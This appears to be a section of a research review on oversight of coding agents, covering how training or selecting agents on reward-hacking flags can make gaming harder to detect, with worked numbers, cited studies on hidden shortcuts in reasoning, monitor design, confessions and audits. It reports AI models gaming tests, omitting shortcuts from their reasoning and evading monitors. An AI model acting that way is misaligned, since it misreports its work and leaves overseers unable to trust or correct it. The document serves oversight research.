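The evidence is strongest for speed. Support for better judgement comes mainly from fact-checking, where the people were not reviewing an agent's work.

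| Design choice | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Link each claim to the evidence | People checked work faster in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues | Whether they catch more errors |
| Show evidence without a verdict | It helped new fact-checkers in the experiment by Jain and colleagues | Whether it helps practised reviewers, or anyone looking for gaming |
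| Pause for the user at each major step | People explained the agent's work better in the study by Sabouri and colleagues | Whether it beats a good review screen |
| Ask for fewer approvals | Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts with a sandbox | Whether people read the remaining ones |
| Mark claims of success that no logged action checked | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose it after finding such claims in agents' summaries | Whether reviewers notice the mark and act on it |
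| Put a warning label on a metric | No direct test in these studies | Whether it changes any decisions |

The study by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to testing a label. Participants learned in the introduction that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement, but they still missed most of the hidden defects. Everyone received this notice, so the study can't show whether they would have missed more without it. The notice also didn't appear beside each passing result.

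Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out. Learning about their own misses may have helped more than the general notice, although they had also had more practice by then.

In a direct test, two groups of reviewers would see the same runs and scores, but only one group would also see a label such as "These tests don't cover refunds". Some of the passes would need to be false and others correct, because a label that made reviewers reject everything would be useless even though they would catch every false pass. The researchers would then compare how many passes of each kind the two groups accepted.

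## What happens when agents are trained or selected on the flags?

A low flag count is itself a proxy for good conduct. The count can fall because an agent games its metrics less, or because its gaming has become harder to detect. Once developers train an agent to avoid flags, or use the flag count to choose between agents, the count becomes a target and Goodhart's law applies to it.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) separates two forms of gaming. In explicit hacking, the shortcut is visible in what the model writes, such as its reasoning, so a detector that reads the reasoning may catch it. In implicit hacking, the reasoning plausibly describes honest work and omits the shortcut. Penalizing explicit hacking can increase implicit hacking.

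### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

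The 61% drop is in word counts, so the number of shortcuts the model mentioned may have fallen by much less. If shortcuts became 26% more common, in line with those features of the solutions, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the final 126. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by about 10%, while unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A reviewer searching for the usual words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

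In a comparable run where the model's thoughts weren't visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The penalty may not have caused the rise in gaming, since training on a grader that can be fooled tends to increase gaming anyway. Google cites the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same danger in 2025. They found that penalizing a model for revealing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat could lead it to leave out the plan and still cheat. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) calls monitoring a model's reasoning "fragile", citing their work.

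### Why unmentioned gaming can earn more

Some gamed runs happen not to mention the shortcut, so they escape the penalty and score higher. Reinforcement learning then makes runs like them more common, even if the model doesn't intend any of this.

Suppose a pass earns 1 point, honest work passes 40% of the time, and gaming always passes. The detector wrongly flags 5% of honest runs and catches 90% of the gaming that an agent mentions in its reasoning. If the detector has only the reasoning, it catches 10% of the gaming that an agent doesn't mention. If it also has the agent's commands and files, it catches 90% of that too.

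| Training setup | Honest work | Gaming, mentioned | Gaming, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flag costs 2, detector reads only the reasoning | 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flag costs 2, detector also sees actions | 0.30 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Flag costs 0.5, detector also sees actions | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Honest work earns the most only in the third row. In general, if p is the chance that honest work passes, d the share of gamed runs that the detector catches and f the share of honest runs it flags, gaming stops paying once the cost of a flag exceeds

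(1 − p) / (d − f)

That penalty is about 0.7 with the better detector. It rises to 12 when the agent doesn't mention the gaming and the detector reads only the agent's reasoning, and a penalty that large would push the average honest run's score below zero. Raising the penalty is therefore a poor substitute for giving the detector better evidence.

### Penalties that did reduce gaming

Some researchers recommend training agents more on how they reach their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of models answering science questions, conjectures that models guess and check because training rewards only the final answer. It suggests that developers "penalize the process, not only the outcome". Several experiments support this recommendation, and most of them used detectors that examined more than the model's account of its work.

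*The Verification Horizon* reports the largest gains. In the Qwen Team's training data, runs that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so ordinary training would tend to reinforce retrieval. The team built a monitor to search each run's commands, network access, file edits and final patch for known shortcuts, and penalized the runs it flagged.

| Benchmark | Pass rate, no monitor | Pass rate, with monitor | Unflagged passes, no monitor | Unflagged passes, with monitor |
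|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 61.1% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Flagged passes fell from an average of 28.6% of runs to 0.6%. The ordinary pass rate also fell on all three benchmarks, so a team comparing only pass rates would have kept the model that gamed more.

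The same monitor supplied the penalty and decided which passes were clean, so any gaming it had stopped catching would count as clean in the last column. The Qwen Team reduced this risk by updating the monitor throughout training. After each interval, an AI reviewer read recent runs, mainly ones that had passed or had triggered the monitor, and the team added any recurring new shortcuts to the list.

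Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B under a prompt that permitted cheating, and subtracted their detector's score, multiplied by 2 or 10, from the reward for passing. A separate judge, GPT-5.4, decided which passes involved cheating. Cheating fell from 82–91% of passes to 1–5%. Weaker penalties did not suppress it, much as in the last row of the illustration. The detector was also trained on labels from GPT-5.4, so it and the judge may miss the same cheating.

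*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether the effect carries over to other tasks. The researchers penalized a small model that had already learned to game its tests. As they increased the penalty, its gaming rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems outside its training and from 14% to 3% on another. Filtering the gamed examples out of an earlier stage of training worked better and kept gaming near zero from then on. Both methods depend on knowing which runs were gamed, or at least which really succeeded, and that information is usually unavailable outside a purpose-built testbed.

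Penalties can also be updated as gaming changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added penalties during training as new habits appeared in a model's counseling replies and creative writing. This allowed longer training and produced better responses, whereas retraining the reward model on the same habits did not prevent the gaming. The method can penalize a habit only after it appears in the model's output. Without the penalties, habits that earned high rewards in responses also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may therefore not fully protect it from these habits.

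These results are compatible with Google's. Penalizing a model based on its recorded actions can make honest work the better option, but if the penalty is based on the model's own account, the model can avoid it by changing that account.

### Choosing agents by their flags

A team can get the same effect without training, by keeping whichever agent gets fewer flags. Suppose one agent games 100 of 1,000 runs and the detector catches 80 of them, while another games 120 and the detector catches only 36. The team will choose the second agent, even though it games more runs. Claude Opus 4.7 would have had this sort of advantage in AISI's study under a detector that relied on written reasoning, because it rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that AISI classed as cheating.

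Chance also makes selection less reliable. If a team tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 runs each, and each prompt draws five flags on average, the prompt with the fewest flags will have one or none more than half the time. The team should rerun that prompt on new tasks before trusting its lower count.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Picking prompts by hand applies a similar pressure outside training, but no one knows how strongly it favors hidden gaming in practice.

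Comparisons between model versions are ambiguous for the same reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra may therefore have misbehaved about half as often as Sol, or just as often with the detector catching about half as much.

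At least part of the improvement is probably real, because Astra was also better at staying within its authorized scope in OpenAI's other evaluations. OpenAI doesn't say that training on flags made the model harder to monitor, and its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade them. But the trend isn't confined to one company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports the same trend in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, and in some respects it was faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

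### Keeping some checks out of training

A developer can train with one detector and reserve another for measurement. If the first raises fewer flags after training and the second doesn't, the gaming has probably changed form. The reserved detector should use different evidence, such as the host's file records instead of the transcript, so that the two don't miss the same kinds of gaming.

The drawback is that developers will see gaming they can't directly train away. If they keep adjusting the training until the second detector also stops raising flags, they have selected on it and need a third detector.

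Held-out tests can also be kept in reserve. Gabor and colleagues found that they added very little to a model judge's ability to detect gaming, but the experiment used ordinary coding agents. A judge is likely to be less reliable for an agent trained to satisfy it, so an independent test should be most useful in that case, though it still needs to be separate from the tests used for training.

### Auditing runs without a flag

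Random audits of unflagged runs can also show whether training reduced the gaming or only the flags. Suppose that before training, a detector correctly flags 50 gamed runs in 1,000, and an audit finds gaming in 1% of the rest. After training, it correctly flags 10 in 1,000, but the audit finds gaming in 4% of the rest. Flags have fallen by 80%, but the estimated total number of gamed runs has fallen by only 17%, from about 60 to 50.

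This works only if the sample is random. The Qwen Team favors runs that pass or trigger the monitor, which helps find new shortcuts, but a sample chosen this way can't give the rate for all runs unless someone corrects for how the runs were chosen.

Audits take a lot of reviewer time when gaming is rare. If a share q of unflagged runs involves gaming, a reviewer has to read about 3/q of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That is 59 runs when q is 5% and 299 when it is 1%. At 15 minutes per run, reading 299 takes about 75 hours. A small team could instead audit a few runs every week and combine the results, as long as the agent and its tasks stay much the same.

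### Training agents to report their own shortcuts

Agents could also report their own gaming, which would save reviewers from looking for it. But if an admission lowers the reward for the work, training will discourage admissions, much as Google's penalty discouraged talk of hacking. Developers therefore need to score the report separately from the work, and only for accuracy.

OpenAI tested this approach in late 2025 under the name "confessions". After answering, a model wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, and nothing in the report affected the reward for the answer. The model often admitted misbehavior, and training made its reports modestly more honest. Plenty of room for improvement remains, since fewer than half of the answers in AISI's study described the model's cheating as wrong.

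Scoring an agent's report also requires someone to know what the agent did, which is harder when it used a shortcut nobody had thought of than when it opened a planted answer file. Agents that report known shortcuts honestly may therefore not do the same for new ones. And because an agent's admission doesn't reduce its reward for the task, that reward still favors gaming unless developers fix the grader.

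*Monitorability Is Trainable*, as one October 2026 paper is titled, sums up a related idea: train the model so that its reasoning stays informative, without asking for an admission. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out a training objective for this, and *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proposes one that needs no examples labeled as cheating. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output, and Y the property a monitor cares about, such as whether the output games the tests. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

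I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The left side is how much the reasoning reveals about the output, and training can increase it without access to Y. The first term on the right is the part that helps the monitor. The second covers everything else, such as which function the agent edited, so the total could rise while the reasoning revealed less about gaming. The paper rules this out by assuming that training never removes information about the output from the reasoning. A penalty on the reasoning tends to remove such information, so the assumption is least secure when developers use one, which is also when they would most need it to hold.

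If an agent admits to taking a shortcut, the interface can flag it immediately and link to the relevant step. A run with no admission should keep the label "No flag raised" and stay in the pool for random audits.
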